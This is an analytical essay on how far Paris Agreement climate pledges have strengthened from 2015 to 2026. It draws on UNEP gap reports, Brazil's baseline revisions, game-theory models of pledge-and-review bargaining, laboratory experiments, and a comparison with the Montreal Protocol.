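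No body under the Paris Agreement can apply the Court's standard either. The rules forbid the expert teams that review national reports from judging whether a pledge is adequate. The compliance committee may ask why a country has not submitted a pledge but may not examine the content of pledges, and the stocktake considers only collective progress. *Law as Provocation* (2026), published by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argues more broadly that the opinion goes beyond both political consensus and the capacity to enforce it.

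National courts have more power over their own governments. In January 2026 the Hague District Court held that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully because its climate policy did not contribute equitably to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and it cited the ICJ's opinion in choosing that standard. A Brazilian court had used the same standard in August 2025 in a case about licensing coal-fired plants, though an appeal overturned its decision. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) points out that the ICJ also found obligations in customary and human rights law that apply to states outside the climate treaties, so leaving the Paris Agreement would not remove every duty of this kind. But litigation works only where judges are independent and will hear such cases, so it is likely to put the most pressure on governments that already accept legal limits on their climate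 policy.

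## What successive rounds of Paris pledges changed, 2015–2026

Governments have made three rounds of pledges under the Paris Agreement. The second, in 2020 and 2021, lowered promised emissions for 2030 by several per cent. The third, in 2025 and 2026, set targets for 2035 and barely changed those for 2030. Each year, the Emissions Gap Report from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the cuts needed to meet the agreement's temperature goals. In October 2026, UNEP projected 2.6°C of warming this century even if countries kept all their pledges.

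### Three rounds compared

The figures for the first two rounds come from the UN climate secretariat's reports of 2015, 2016 and 2021 and from UNEP's 2021 gap report. All tonnages are in carbon dioxide equivalent.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target year | 2030 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early count | 147 parties with 86% of emissions by October 2015 | 75 parties with about 30% of emissions by the end of 2020, the deadline | about 5% of parties by February 2025, the deadline |
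| Later count | 189 parties by April 2016 | 151 parties by November 2021 | 128 parties with 78% of emissions by the end of 2025 |
| Estimated effect if countries keep their pledges | 2030 emissions about 3.6 billion tonnes lower than without pledges | 2030 emissions about 4 billion tonnes lower than under the first pledges | 2035 emissions 11–15% below 2025, almost no change to 2030 targets |

Governments wrote the first pledges before the Paris Agreement existed. Those that were ready were supposed to submit by March 2015, but only a handful did, including the European Union, Mexico and the United States. Most of the others submitted by 1 October, in time for the secretariat to assess the pledges' combined effect before the Paris conference. It projected that, with the pledges, global emissions would be 56.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2030, about 6 per cent less than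 without them but more than in 2015.

The second round was due in 2020, but the pandemic delayed that year's conference to November 2021, and many governments used the extra time. UNEP estimated that the new pledges, together with targets that China, Japan and South Korea had announced but not yet submitted, would lower 2030 emissions by 7.5 per cent compared with the first round. Limiting warming to 2°C required a cut of 30 per cent, or 55 per cent for 1.5°C. Just before the third round, the pledges implied emissions of 51.5 billion tonnes in 2030, according to UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*. That is roughly 5 billion tonnes below the total implied by the 2015 pledges, though changes in data and methods explain some of the difference.

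Tandon and Keating (2025) report in *UNEP*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that 95 per cent of countries missed the third round's February 2025 deadline. The secretariat's autumn report therefore covered only about 30 per cent of world emissions, and the secretariat warned readers not to draw global conclusions from it. UNEP's figure for the same date was 63 per cent because UNEP also counted targets that governments had only announced, including those of China and the EU.

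The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counted 53 submissions in November 2025 alone, around the time of that year's conference in Belém, Brazil. The secretariat published a fuller total on 10 November, the day the conference opened, so delegates had almost no time to study it beforehand. That total covered 113 parties with 69 per cent of emissions, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025).

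By the end of the year, India and Argentina were the only members of the G20 group of large economies that had not submitted a new pledge. UNDP's count of 128 parties includes the United States, which left the agreement a few weeks later. Some submissions lack an emissions target for 2035. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, counts 104 parties that had submitted a 2035 target by the end of March 2026, out of 180 with an active pledge.

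### The same percentage, a weaker target

A percentage target depends on the figure it starts from, and a government can change that figure when it updates its pledge. Brazil's first pledge included an indicative target of cutting emissions 43 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. In December 2020 the government confirmed the 43 per cent but used a newer national inventory, which raised the estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion.

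| Brazil's pledge | Emissions in 2005 (billion tonnes) | Promised cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 2.6 | 53% | 1.2 |

Brazil's 2020 update raised its emissions allowance for 2030 by about a third. Revising the inventory was reasonable, because much of Brazil's total comes from deforestation, which is hard to measure, and better data can show that past emissions were higher. But to keep the same limit under the revised inventory, the government would have had to raise the promised cut to about 57 per cent. It restored the original limit only in 2023, after a change of president. The 2030 target was therefore no lower after eight years and three updates, although Brazil added a lower target for 2035 in 2024.

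Mexico's update of December 2020 had a similar effect. Mexico had promised to keep its 2030 emissions 22 per cent below "business as usual", the level it expected without new climate policies. The update kept the 22 per cent but raised the expected level from 973 to 991 million tonnes, so the target allowed about 14 million tonnes more emissions. Greenpeace challenged the update, and a Mexican court suspended it in 2021. In 2022 Mexico promised a 35 per cent cut. Targets of this kind are even easier to loosen than Brazil's, because they are measured against the government's own forecast.

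### Requests to strengthen the 2030 targets

At the Glasgow conference in November 2021, the parties asked one another to revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2022 and strengthen them where necessary. The secretariat had received only 24 new or updated pledges by late September 2022. UNEP estimated that the pledges made since Glasgow would lower 2030 emissions by half a billion tonnes, or less than 1 per cent.

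The parties repeated the request in December 2023, when they concluded the first global stocktake, and set a new deadline of the end of 2024. They had found that existing pledges would bring 2030 emissions only about 2 per cent below the 2019 level, while limiting warming to 1.5°C required a 43 per cent cut. They expected 2.1–2.8°C of warming if countries carried out their pledges in full. They also called on countries to help triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, double the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency by the same year and move away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

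Tandon and Keating report that by September 2025 only 13 countries, accounting for less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. No G20 member had strengthened its target. UNEP concluded that the new pledges had no effect on the gap between promised and required emissions in 2030.

Of the 64 parties in the UNFCCC secretariat's autumn 2025 report, 88 per cent said the stocktake had informed their new pledge, and 80 per cent explained how. This is weak evidence of influence, since a government can cite the stocktake without changing its target. A better sign of progress is that 89 per cent of these parties now had targets covering their whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous pledges. Where a target used to leave out some gases or sectors, wider coverage can tighten it even if the percentage cut stays the same.

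### Do the 2035 targets speed up the cuts?

Taken together, the 2035 targets do not require faster yearly emissions cuts than the 2030 targets did, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. The agency based this finding on pledges from more than 130 countries, which cover almost 75 per cent of energy-related emissions.

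The secretariat's figures for the 64 parties allow a rough check. Their new pledges would bring their combined emissions to 13.0 billion tonnes in 2035, 17 per cent below the 2019 level and 6 per cent below the level their previous pledges implied for 2030. They therefore emitted about 15.7 billion tonnes in 2019, and their previous pledges implied about 13.8 billion tonnes in 2030.

| Period | Promised fall (billion tonnes) | Years | Fall per year (billion tonnes) |
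|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 to 2030 | 1.8 | 11 | 0.17 |
| 2030 to 2035 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.17 |

The new round thus continued the planned emissions cuts at almost exactly the same pace. The secretariat points out that this pace leads roughly to the parties' net zero targets, mostly set for 2050, which is a fair defence of any single pledge. A country with a 2035 pledge has also promised more than one whose pledge ends in 2030. But these parties did not promise faster cuts in response to the stocktake, and a country that misses its 2030 target will have to cut faster to return to the planned path.

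### The 2025 Emissions Gap Report

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, published in November 2025, projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries fully implemented their pledges, compared with 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. The lower end of each range assumes countries also carry out their conditional pledges, which depend on outside support such as foreign finance. UNEP estimates a 66 per cent chance that warming will stay below each of these figures.

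The projection had fallen by about 0.3°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes a third of this to changes in method and two-thirds to new pledges and updated projections of countries' policies. It also warns that the coming American withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C. That left an improvement of roughly 0.1°C, only part of which came from new pledges, because the policy projections had improved too. The projection that also counts long-term net zero promises stayed at 1.9°C.

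The new pledges made more difference to emissions in 2035, narrowing the gap to UNEP's 2°C and 1.5°C pathways by 4 to 6 billion tonnes compared with the previous year's report. Full implementation would bring emissions 12–15 per cent below the 2019 level, or 9–11 per cent without the American pledge. UNEP estimated that cuts of 35 per cent were needed for 2°C and 55 per cent for 1.5°C.

UNEP also found that countries were not on course to meet their existing pledges. Under current policies, world emissions in 2030 would be 5 billion tonnes higher than the unconditional pledges allow. Britain and Canada were likely to miss their targets. Turkey and Russia were likely to emit less than their targets allowed, so those targets required no new action.

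### American withdrawal and the higher projection of 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had also left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. The IEA treats the second withdrawal as abandoning the country's April 2021 pledge to cut emissions by 50–52 per cent by 2030 and its December 2024 pledge to cut them by 61–66 per cent by 2035, both from 2005 levels. UNEP calculated in 2025 that the American pledge made up about a quarter of the worldwide cut that countries had promised for 2035.

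In October 2026 UNEP raised its projection of warming under fully implemented pledges to 2.6°C, about 0.1°C higher than the year before. UNEP, quoted in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), attributed the increase to the formal American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, and did not cite weaker pledges from the remaining countries.

UNEP's 2025 report put world emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes. The 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a post on an environmental blog, put 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, slightly less than in 2024. UNEP had therefore raised its figure for 2024 by about 0.8 billion tonnes.

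The American withdrawal mainly changed which pledges UNEP counted. Its 2025 pledge-based projection still included the American pledge, although the government had already dismantled many of the policies needed to meet it. The projection for current policies already reflected those reversals, and it stayed at 2.8°C in 2026.

A second set of projections supports this explanation. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, had already removed the American targets in 2025, and its projection of warming under countries' 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C in 2026, according to its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The group estimates that losing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C, and UNEP used its data, so the widely reported 0.1°C is rounded up.

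The remaining parties' pledges were thus no weaker, but not much stronger. UNEP's warming projections for pledges and for current policies are now only 0.2°C apart, so even if all the remaining countries met their pledges in full, they would barely improve on what their existing policies will probably deliver.

### How far the pledges fall short

In 2026 UNEP changed the benchmark it measures pledges against, because it no longer thinks warming can be kept within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. The new benchmark is the path with the lowest overshoot still possible. On this path, warming would probably peak at 1.7–1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would also require removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

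| Emissions compared with 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pledges, fully implemented | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |

By 2035 the pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut needed for the lowest-overshoot path, and about half or a little more of the cut needed for 2°C. If countries also carry out their conditional pledges, the gap to the lowest-overshoot path is 16 billion tonnes, compared with 25 billion if measured against the 1.5°C path in the 2025 report. The 9-billion-tonne difference comes entirely from accepting a higher peak temperature, but anyone comparing the two years' headline gaps would mistake it for progress.

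The climate secretariat's October 2026 report gives a much lower figure, a cut of 6 per cent by 2035 (Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*). The secretariat apparently counts from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. Its November 2025 update projected 48.9 billion tonnes in 2035, 12 per cent below 2019, which implies a 2019 level of about 55.6 billion. A 6 per cent cut from that level leaves 52.2 billion tonnes, about 11 per cent below UNEP's total for 2025. The two estimates are consistent, at least at the lower end of UNEP's range. The newspaper links the fall from the previous year's estimate to the American withdrawal.

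### COP31 and the missing guidance

Countries already have to explain how they set their targets, including the starting point, and 91 per cent of the parties in the secretariat's 2025 report supplied the required information. Analysts can therefore easily detect a change like Brazil's, but the guidance doesn't forbid it. At COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, the parties failed to agree on further guidance on pledges. That guidance could have dealt with the problem, for example by recommending that countries state every target in tonnes or recalculate the percentage whenever the inventory changes.

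Chatterjee and Kung report that governments in Antalya also failed to agree on the work programme they had set up in Glasgow to speed up emissions cuts this decade. The fourth round of pledges is due in 2030, so there is still time to adopt guidance for it. The third round is largely complete, and new guidance would affect those pledges only if governments chose to revise them.

COP31 ran two days over and was the longest conference in the history of the climate talks, according to *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026). Paul found more progress outside the negotiations, where at least 15 countries announced new clean energy commitments. These could lower emissions without appearing in any Paris pledge. In 2025, the secretariat had also noticed that countries' domestic plans for renewable energy and some other measures went well beyond their pledges.

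### Technology, domestic policy and the Paris Agreement

The policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to warming of just under 4°C, according to UNEP's 2025 report, compared with 2.8°C under the policies of 2025. UNEP calls the agreement "pivotal" in bringing the projection down. The UNFCCC secretariat makes a similar case, noting that before Paris, emissions were expected to rise by 20–48 per cent by 2035, according to GreenTech Lead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*. But UNEP also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic predictions. Some of the fall in projected warming therefore comes from correcting forecasts that underestimated clean energy, and would have occurred even if no government had changed its policies after 2015.

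China's latest pledge probably reflects its boom in renewable power more than it drives it, because the boom was well under way before the pledge. In 2025 UNEP projected for the first time that Chinese emissions would peak that year, because renewable power was growing faster than demand for electricity. The pledge, announced in September 2025, is to cut emissions by 7–10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Analysts quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said China tends to set modest targets.

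Cheap solar power is partly a result of government policy. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks down the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 into engineering causes, such as higher efficiency and cheaper silicon, and traces these to research, larger factories and manufacturing experience. It attributes about 60 per cent of the total fall to mechanisms encouraged by policies that created a market for panels. Subsidies in countries such as Germany and Japan helped to build that market, but they were introduced years before the Paris Agreement and so were not a result of the pledge cycle.

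There is also good evidence that national climate laws reduce emissions. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, allowing for differences in income and other factors. Each additional law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78 per cent in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. It estimates that by 2016 these laws were preventing 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. However, countries that pass climate laws may differ from others in ways the study did not account for, and the data end just as the Paris Agreement took effect.

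Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) found a more sobering result in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*. They looked for sudden, large falls in the emissions of particular sectors in 41 countries, then checked which of some 1,500 policies governments had introduced around the same time. They found only 63 such falls, which cut emissions by a total of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. The method misses policies that work gradually, so it probably understates the total effect, but it suggests that most policies do not produce a quick, large cut on their own.

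These studies support the view that domestic policy matters, but they do not show whether the Paris Agreement caused governments to adopt the policies. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies stayed at 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, fell to 2.6°C in 2025 and is now back at 2.7°C, a rise the group attributes mostly to better data. Most of the improvement since 2015 must therefore have come before 2021. If each round of pledges pushed governments into stronger policies, the projection should have kept falling after the second round. The agreement may still have kept the projection from getting worse, for instance by discouraging governments from abandoning their policies when energy prices rose.

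The Paris Agreement's effect is hard to test because almost every country joined within a few years, leaving few outside it for comparison. The American withdrawal doesn't provide a clean comparison either, because the government that left also reversed climate policies, and it would probably have reversed many of them even if it had stayed. In 2025 UNEP raised its projection for American emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes, mainly because of those reversals.

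## Models and experiments on voluntary pledging

Economists study voluntary pledging with mathematical models and laboratory games played for money, because too few countries are outside the Paris Agreement to compare with its members. In the models, a given set of countries promises less when each writes its own pledge than when they bargain over all the cuts together, although more countries may be willing to take part. In the laboratory, reviewing one another's pledges did little to change what players later did, except in a game where any player could cancel the whole deal.

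### Harstad's bargaining model

Harstad (2022), in *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining*, models the talks that led to the Paris Agreement as a game:

1. Every country proposes its own contribution without seeing the other proposals.
2. All countries see the full set, and each accepts or rejects it.
3. If everyone accepts, the pledges stand. If anyone rejects the set, all the countries wait and then start again.

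Under voluntary pledging, a country can propose only its own cut, whereas in ordinary bargaining it can propose a complete deal, offering to cut more if others do the same.

Suppose first that every country knows exactly how much delay would harm the others. Each can then pledge slightly less than the others expect, because they would lose more by waiting for a better offer than by accepting the shortfall. Every country can do this, so the pledges shrink until each country offers only what it would have done anyway.

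Uncertainty can prevent this collapse. A government's willingness to hold up a deal depends on what else needs its attention, which other governments cannot fully predict. A country that lowers its pledge therefore risks having the pledge rejected and the deal delayed. As a result, it pledges as if it gave some weight, *w*, to each other country's gains. If *w* is 0, the country considers only itself, and if *w* is 1, it values another country's gain as much as its own.

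In ordinary joint bargaining, *w* is 1. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018) shows that under pledging, *w* lies between 0 and 1/2 for similar countries whose patience varies independently. The upper limit comes from the chance that another country hardly minds waiting, since only such a country would reject a set of pledges over a tiny cut in one of them. In the model, the cost of delay varies symmetrically around an average of 1, so it lies between 0 and 2. The probability density at zero, which sets *w*, is 1/2 if all values in that range are equally likely and lower if values near the average are more likely.

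The weight also falls if countries tend to become patient at the same time. Other countries are then most likely to reject a pledge when delay would do the pledging country little harm, so that country has less reason to make a generous offer.

#### An example with ten countries

In Harstad's example, each unit a country contributes is worth α to every other country. Contributing *x* units costs the country β*x*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The contribution *x* counts only what the country does beyond its plans without a treaty. With *n* countries, one more unit brings the others a total of (*n* − 1)α, to which the contributor gives weight *w*, and costs it β*x*. It stops where the two are equal:

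*x* = *w*(*n* − 1)α/β

For ten countries, with α and β both equal to 1, joint bargaining gives a contribution of 9 units per country and a net gain of 40.5 each. Pledging gives a contribution of 4.5 and a net gain of 30.4 if *w* is 1/2, and a contribution of 2.25 and a net gain of 17.7 if *w* is 1/4. Halving contributions from 9 to 4.5 loses only a quarter of the gain, because countries give up the most expensive units.

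### Why weaker pledges can attract more countries

A country that stays out contributes nothing and still benefits from what the others do. But its absence makes them contribute less, because they no longer take its gains into account. Harstad calculates that the largest group that no member wants to leave has 1 + 2/*w* members, rounded down. The table applies this formula to the ten countries.

| Procedure | Each contributes if all ten take part | Total | Countries that choose to take part | Each contributes | Total |
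|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint bargaining, *w* = 1 | 9 | 90 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Pledging, *w* = 1/2 | 4.5 | 45 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Pledging, *w* = 1/4 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

Under joint bargaining, a fourth member would do better by leaving. With four members, each would contribute 3 units and gain 4.5. If one left, the other three would still contribute 2 units each, and the one that left would gain 6 without contributing anything.

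Voluntary participation thus reverses the ranking, and the weakest pledges produce the largest total. But that total is only a fifth of what joint bargaining would produce if all ten countries had to take part. The argument for pledging depends on countries being free to stay out, and it is weaker if a treaty can penalize those that do.

In the full model, countries can also invest in clean energy capacity, which the treaty does not regulate. A country that has promised larger emissions cuts invests more. If membership stays the same, pledging therefore leads to smaller cuts and less investment, but total investment rises if pledging attracts enough extra members.

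Some countries would take part under either procedure. European Union members, for instance, cannot easily opt out of a common environmental agreement. To illustrate the effect of this committed group, Harstad sets *w* at 1/97, the value at which about 195 countries would join. Participants then prefer pledging if the group has 28 members or fewer, but prefer joint bargaining if it has 37, the number of countries that had targets under the Kyoto Protocol. He suggests that later departures from Kyoto shrank the group and made pledging more attractive. The model can fit this history, but the fit is not an independent test because he chose *w* to match the number of countries that joined.

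The model also fits the 2015 talks better than the later rounds. Before the Paris conference, a government that disliked the other pledges could refuse to adopt or join the agreement. Since then, no country has had to approve another's pledge. A government might still fear that a very weak pledge would lead others to withdraw or do less, but it no longer faces the rejection that produces *w* in the model.

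### Eichner and Schopf's case for joint bargaining

Eichner and Schopf (2020), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, change the cost of investment in Harstad's model and reach a different result. In Harstad's model, that cost depends only on how much clean capacity a country adds in a given period. Eichner and Schopf assume it also rises with the capacity the country already has.

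In their model, a demanding agreement can have many more than three members. If one country leaves, the others may sign a contract for only one period so that the country can rejoin afterwards. They then invest little, because new talks are close and a country with more capacity would face larger demands in them. This lower investment also hurts the country that left, which gives it a reason to stay.

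Eichner and Schopf then look at cases in which 37 countries remain under joint bargaining and 195 under pledging. If *w* is 1/97, each of the 37 makes 37 times its no-treaty effort, and each of the 195 makes three times its no-treaty effort. Measured in units of one country's no-treaty effort, joint bargaining adds 37 × 36 = 1,332 and pledging adds 195 × 2 = 390. In these cases, members prefer pledging only if *w* is above 0.0174, that is, if they value another country's gain at more than 1.7 per cent of their own.

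The two models' results are closer than they seem, because Harstad also finds joint bargaining better if 37 countries are committed to it. Joint bargaining's advantage therefore depends on a demanding treaty keeping that many countries, and the departures before Kyoto's second period give some reason to doubt that it can. Both models also treat countries as nearly identical, whereas in reality total emissions depend heavily on a few large emitters.

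In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) studied people who take part in simulated diplomacy, comparing negotiations over individual commitments with negotiations over one common commitment, such as a carbon price that applies to everyone. Their results support the view that a common commitment leads to more ambitious action. This is evidence about what negotiators agree to once they are taking part, whereas the models differ mainly over who would take part.

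### Reviewing pledges in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in Germany play a game in groups of five. Each player had 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Each player would have earned €24 if everyone cooperated fully and €14.50 if everyone followed self-interest, but any one player did better by keeping the chips.

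The players set a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

In every version, average pledges were lower than average targets, and average contributions were lower still. Grading raised pledges, and in two versions also targets, but had little effect on contributions. The largest difference came with grading at the end, where average contributions were 19 per cent higher than without review and the average risk of catastrophe was 62 per cent rather than 84 per cent. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

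Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, gave players a much stronger kind of review. Their 310 participants in New Zealand played 20 rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. In the versions with review, the two pledges became binding if both players approved them. If either refused, neither contributed and each received a fallback payment.

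| Version | Average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | none | none | 2.6 |
| Review, fallback of 12 for both | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Review, fallback of 6 or 18, known before pledging | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Review, fallback of 6 or 18, known only after pledging | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

Review raised average earnings by about 10 per cent in all three versions. Contributions rose most clearly in the version with equal fallback payments, where they declined over the 20 rounds without review but not with it.

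These results support the use of review but not Harstad's explanation of why it works. Lippert and Tremewan's simplified version of his theory predicted pledges of 0 to 2 units when players had equal fallbacks, and of all 12 units when players did not yet know their fallbacks. Players instead pledged less under uncertainty. Many who then drew a high fallback accepted a poor deal, apparently out of kindness, which weakened the threat of rejection. Lippert and Tremewan think review helped because many people will cooperate if others do, and the power to refuse lets them make a generous offer without the risk that a partner will exploit it.

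The reviews under the Paris Agreement are much more like the German students' grades than like this veto. A government can criticise a weak pledge, but its own pledge does not lapse if another country offers too little. A veto would also be harder to use among 195 countries than between two players, because a single objection could cancel everyone's contribution.

### Does naming and shaming raise pledges?

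Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the prospect of criticism can make people promise more. When players could see only the pledges, they gave better grades to those who had pledged more. At the end of the game, however, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades. This is a possible drawback of grading, because a player who expects to be judged on results has a reason to promise less.

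Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested public reputation in a longer game. They recruited 371 people in Singapore, who played in groups of three for 18 rounds. Each player earned money by producing up to 40 units, but higher total production raised the risk of a disaster that wiped out that round's earnings. The group did best if each player produced 19.2 units, while self-interest led to 25.8.

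After three ordinary rounds, some groups made new pledges every three rounds, approved them by majority vote and then decided individually whether to join. Some versions added fines for breaking a pledge. In others, players moved reputation points between the other two members of their group, and the player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

None of this reduced production, which averaged between 23.2 and 24.0 units in all six versions. Players who joined an agreement kept their pledges at least 90 per cent of the time, but most of those pledges required no cut from what they had produced in the first three rounds. In the versions without fines, 33 per cent of pledges required a cut when there was no peer evaluation, and 16 per cent when there was. This drop is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but there is no sign that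 reputation made pledges more ambitious. High producers lost points but did not produce less as a result.

Del Ponte and colleagues review earlier experiments on peer evaluation, which found effects ranging from none to a mild improvement that faded with time. All these experiments are limited evidence about governments, because a student identified only by a letter has little reputation to protect, while a minister may face voters, allies and journalists for years. They suggest that criticism alone has a weak effect when people can avoid it by promising little.

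### Repeated rounds and the ratchet

In *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, Gallier and Sturm (2020) used a repeated game to test rules like the Paris Agreement's principle of progression. In one version, players could not contribute less than in the previous period, and in another they had to contribute more. Players responded by contributing less at the start to avoid large obligations later.

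In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) combined experiments with simulations of repeated negotiations. They found that more frequent rounds helped players build trust, whereas a ratchet made them more cautious. Frequent rounds limit how much a cooperative player can lose at a time. Someone who commits 12 units at once to an uncooperative partner may lose far more than someone who commits 3 and sees what the partner does before deciding on the next 3.

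For climate policy, these results favour shorter cycles over a stricter duty of progression. In Harstad's model, however, shorter cycles discourage investment. A country that builds more clean capacity can expect others to demand larger cuts in the next round, so it invests less as that round approaches. In the last period before new pledges, it invests no more than it would without a treaty. Longer cycles avoid some of this loss but delay when pledges can reflect cheaper technology.

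### Do early pledges make later ones easier?

Weak first pledges may be useful if they make stronger ones possible later. A modest target can prompt investment in clean technology, which lowers the cost of the next emissions cut. It can also increase the number of firms and workers who gain from stricter policy and will support it.

The model includes the first of these effects, because capacity lasts and lets a country cut more later at the same cost, but the laboratory games leave it out. A chip or a unit of production costs the same in every round, so early action can affect later choices only through trust and expectations. Barrett and Dannenberg found that players in the most successful groups gave an average of 12.6 chips in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the groups that were certain to suffer the catastrophe. Part of this gap arises because the first chips count towards the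 final total, and cooperative people probably give more in both stages. But they also report that players reduced their second contribution after seeing others give little in the first, which suggests that a weak start can lower later contributions.

Solar power offers better evidence on costs. The study by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik suggests that a few governments made later action cheaper for all by creating an early market for panels, though they did so before the Paris pledges. The pledges themselves support the idea less so far, since the 2035 targets do not involve faster yearly cuts than the 2030 ones did. A decade may be too short a test, and later cuts may be harder because countries make the cheapest ones first.

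None of these studies tests whether early pledges build political support. Testing this would require comparing countries that had similar economies and politics before their first pledge but promised different amounts, then tracking their clean industries, public opinion and later targets.

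## Why ozone limits tightened more than climate pledges

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had an easier problem than climate negotiators. A few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes reached the market within years, and the United States expected to gain from controls even if it acted alone. The treaty's design also helped, because countries that stayed outside risked losing trade, developing countries received money for their costs, and adjustments bound every party.

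The table compares four groups of chemicals and two climate treaties on four questions. The CFC output figure comes from *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023), and the Kyoto emissions data come from *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008).

| Case | Stricter for the same party and date? | Binding on those who would have refused? | Did behaviour follow? | Would it have happened anyway? |
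|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, from 1995. A 50% cut became a ban | Yes in law, though nobody forced a vote | Yes. Output fell by more than 80% within a decade | Partly. Some large consumers had set similar dates |
| Methyl bromide | Yes. A freeze became a ban | Yes, but with 20 years of exemptions | Yes, slowly. Quarantine uses continue | Probably not by 2005, since growers kept asking for exemptions |
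| HCFCs | Yes, mostly for developing countries | Yes, with a promise of money | Yes. Few countries have exceeded their limits | Largely in the EU, probably not in developing countries |
| HFCs | No | Only on the 176 parties that ratified | Too early to tell, as the first limits are loose | Partly. Some firms switched to save money |
| Kyoto | No. The second round covered later years | No. Each country had to consent | Mixed. Canada was about 30% over its target in 2005 and later withdrew | Often. Russia and Ukraine were far below their limits after their economies shrank |
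| Paris | By several per cent in the second round, hardly at all since | No | Not fully. Emissions are heading above the 2030 pledges | Unclear. Clean energy also became much cheaper |

The parties could have used adjustments in all four ozone treaty cases, but they have never tightened the HFC limits, so having the procedure is not enough to ensure tightening. Ten years may be too short to judge, though, because developing countries' HCFC limits stood unchanged for twelve years before the parties tightened them in 2007.

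Both the ozone treaty and the climate treaties have covered HFCs, so the two approaches can be compared on the same gases. The Kyoto Protocol counted HFCs in one total with carbon dioxide and several other gases, and set no limits for developing countries. In 2008 Barrett suggested that a separate agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol could control such industrial gases better. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did roughly that for HFCs in Kigali in 2016, and most developing countries now have binding limits on them. The treaty's design probably explains much of this wider coverage, though substitutes for HFCs had also improved by then.

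### The ban on trade with outsiders

Parties to the Montreal Protocol may not trade ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, or products containing them such as refrigerators, with countries outside the treaty. The negotiators also planned to extend the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but experts judged this impractical and the parties never adopted it. According to Barrett, the parties had not needed to impose any of these restrictions by 2008, because the threat was enough.

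Suppose a country would save $6 million a year by staying out of the treaty and using cheap CFCs, but would lose $1 million a year in trade for every ten members. With 30 members, it would still gain $3 million a year by staying out. With 60 it would gain nothing, and beyond that it would do better to join, which would raise the cost of staying out for the remaining countries. The figures are invented, but they show how membership can grow slowly at first and then become nearly universal.

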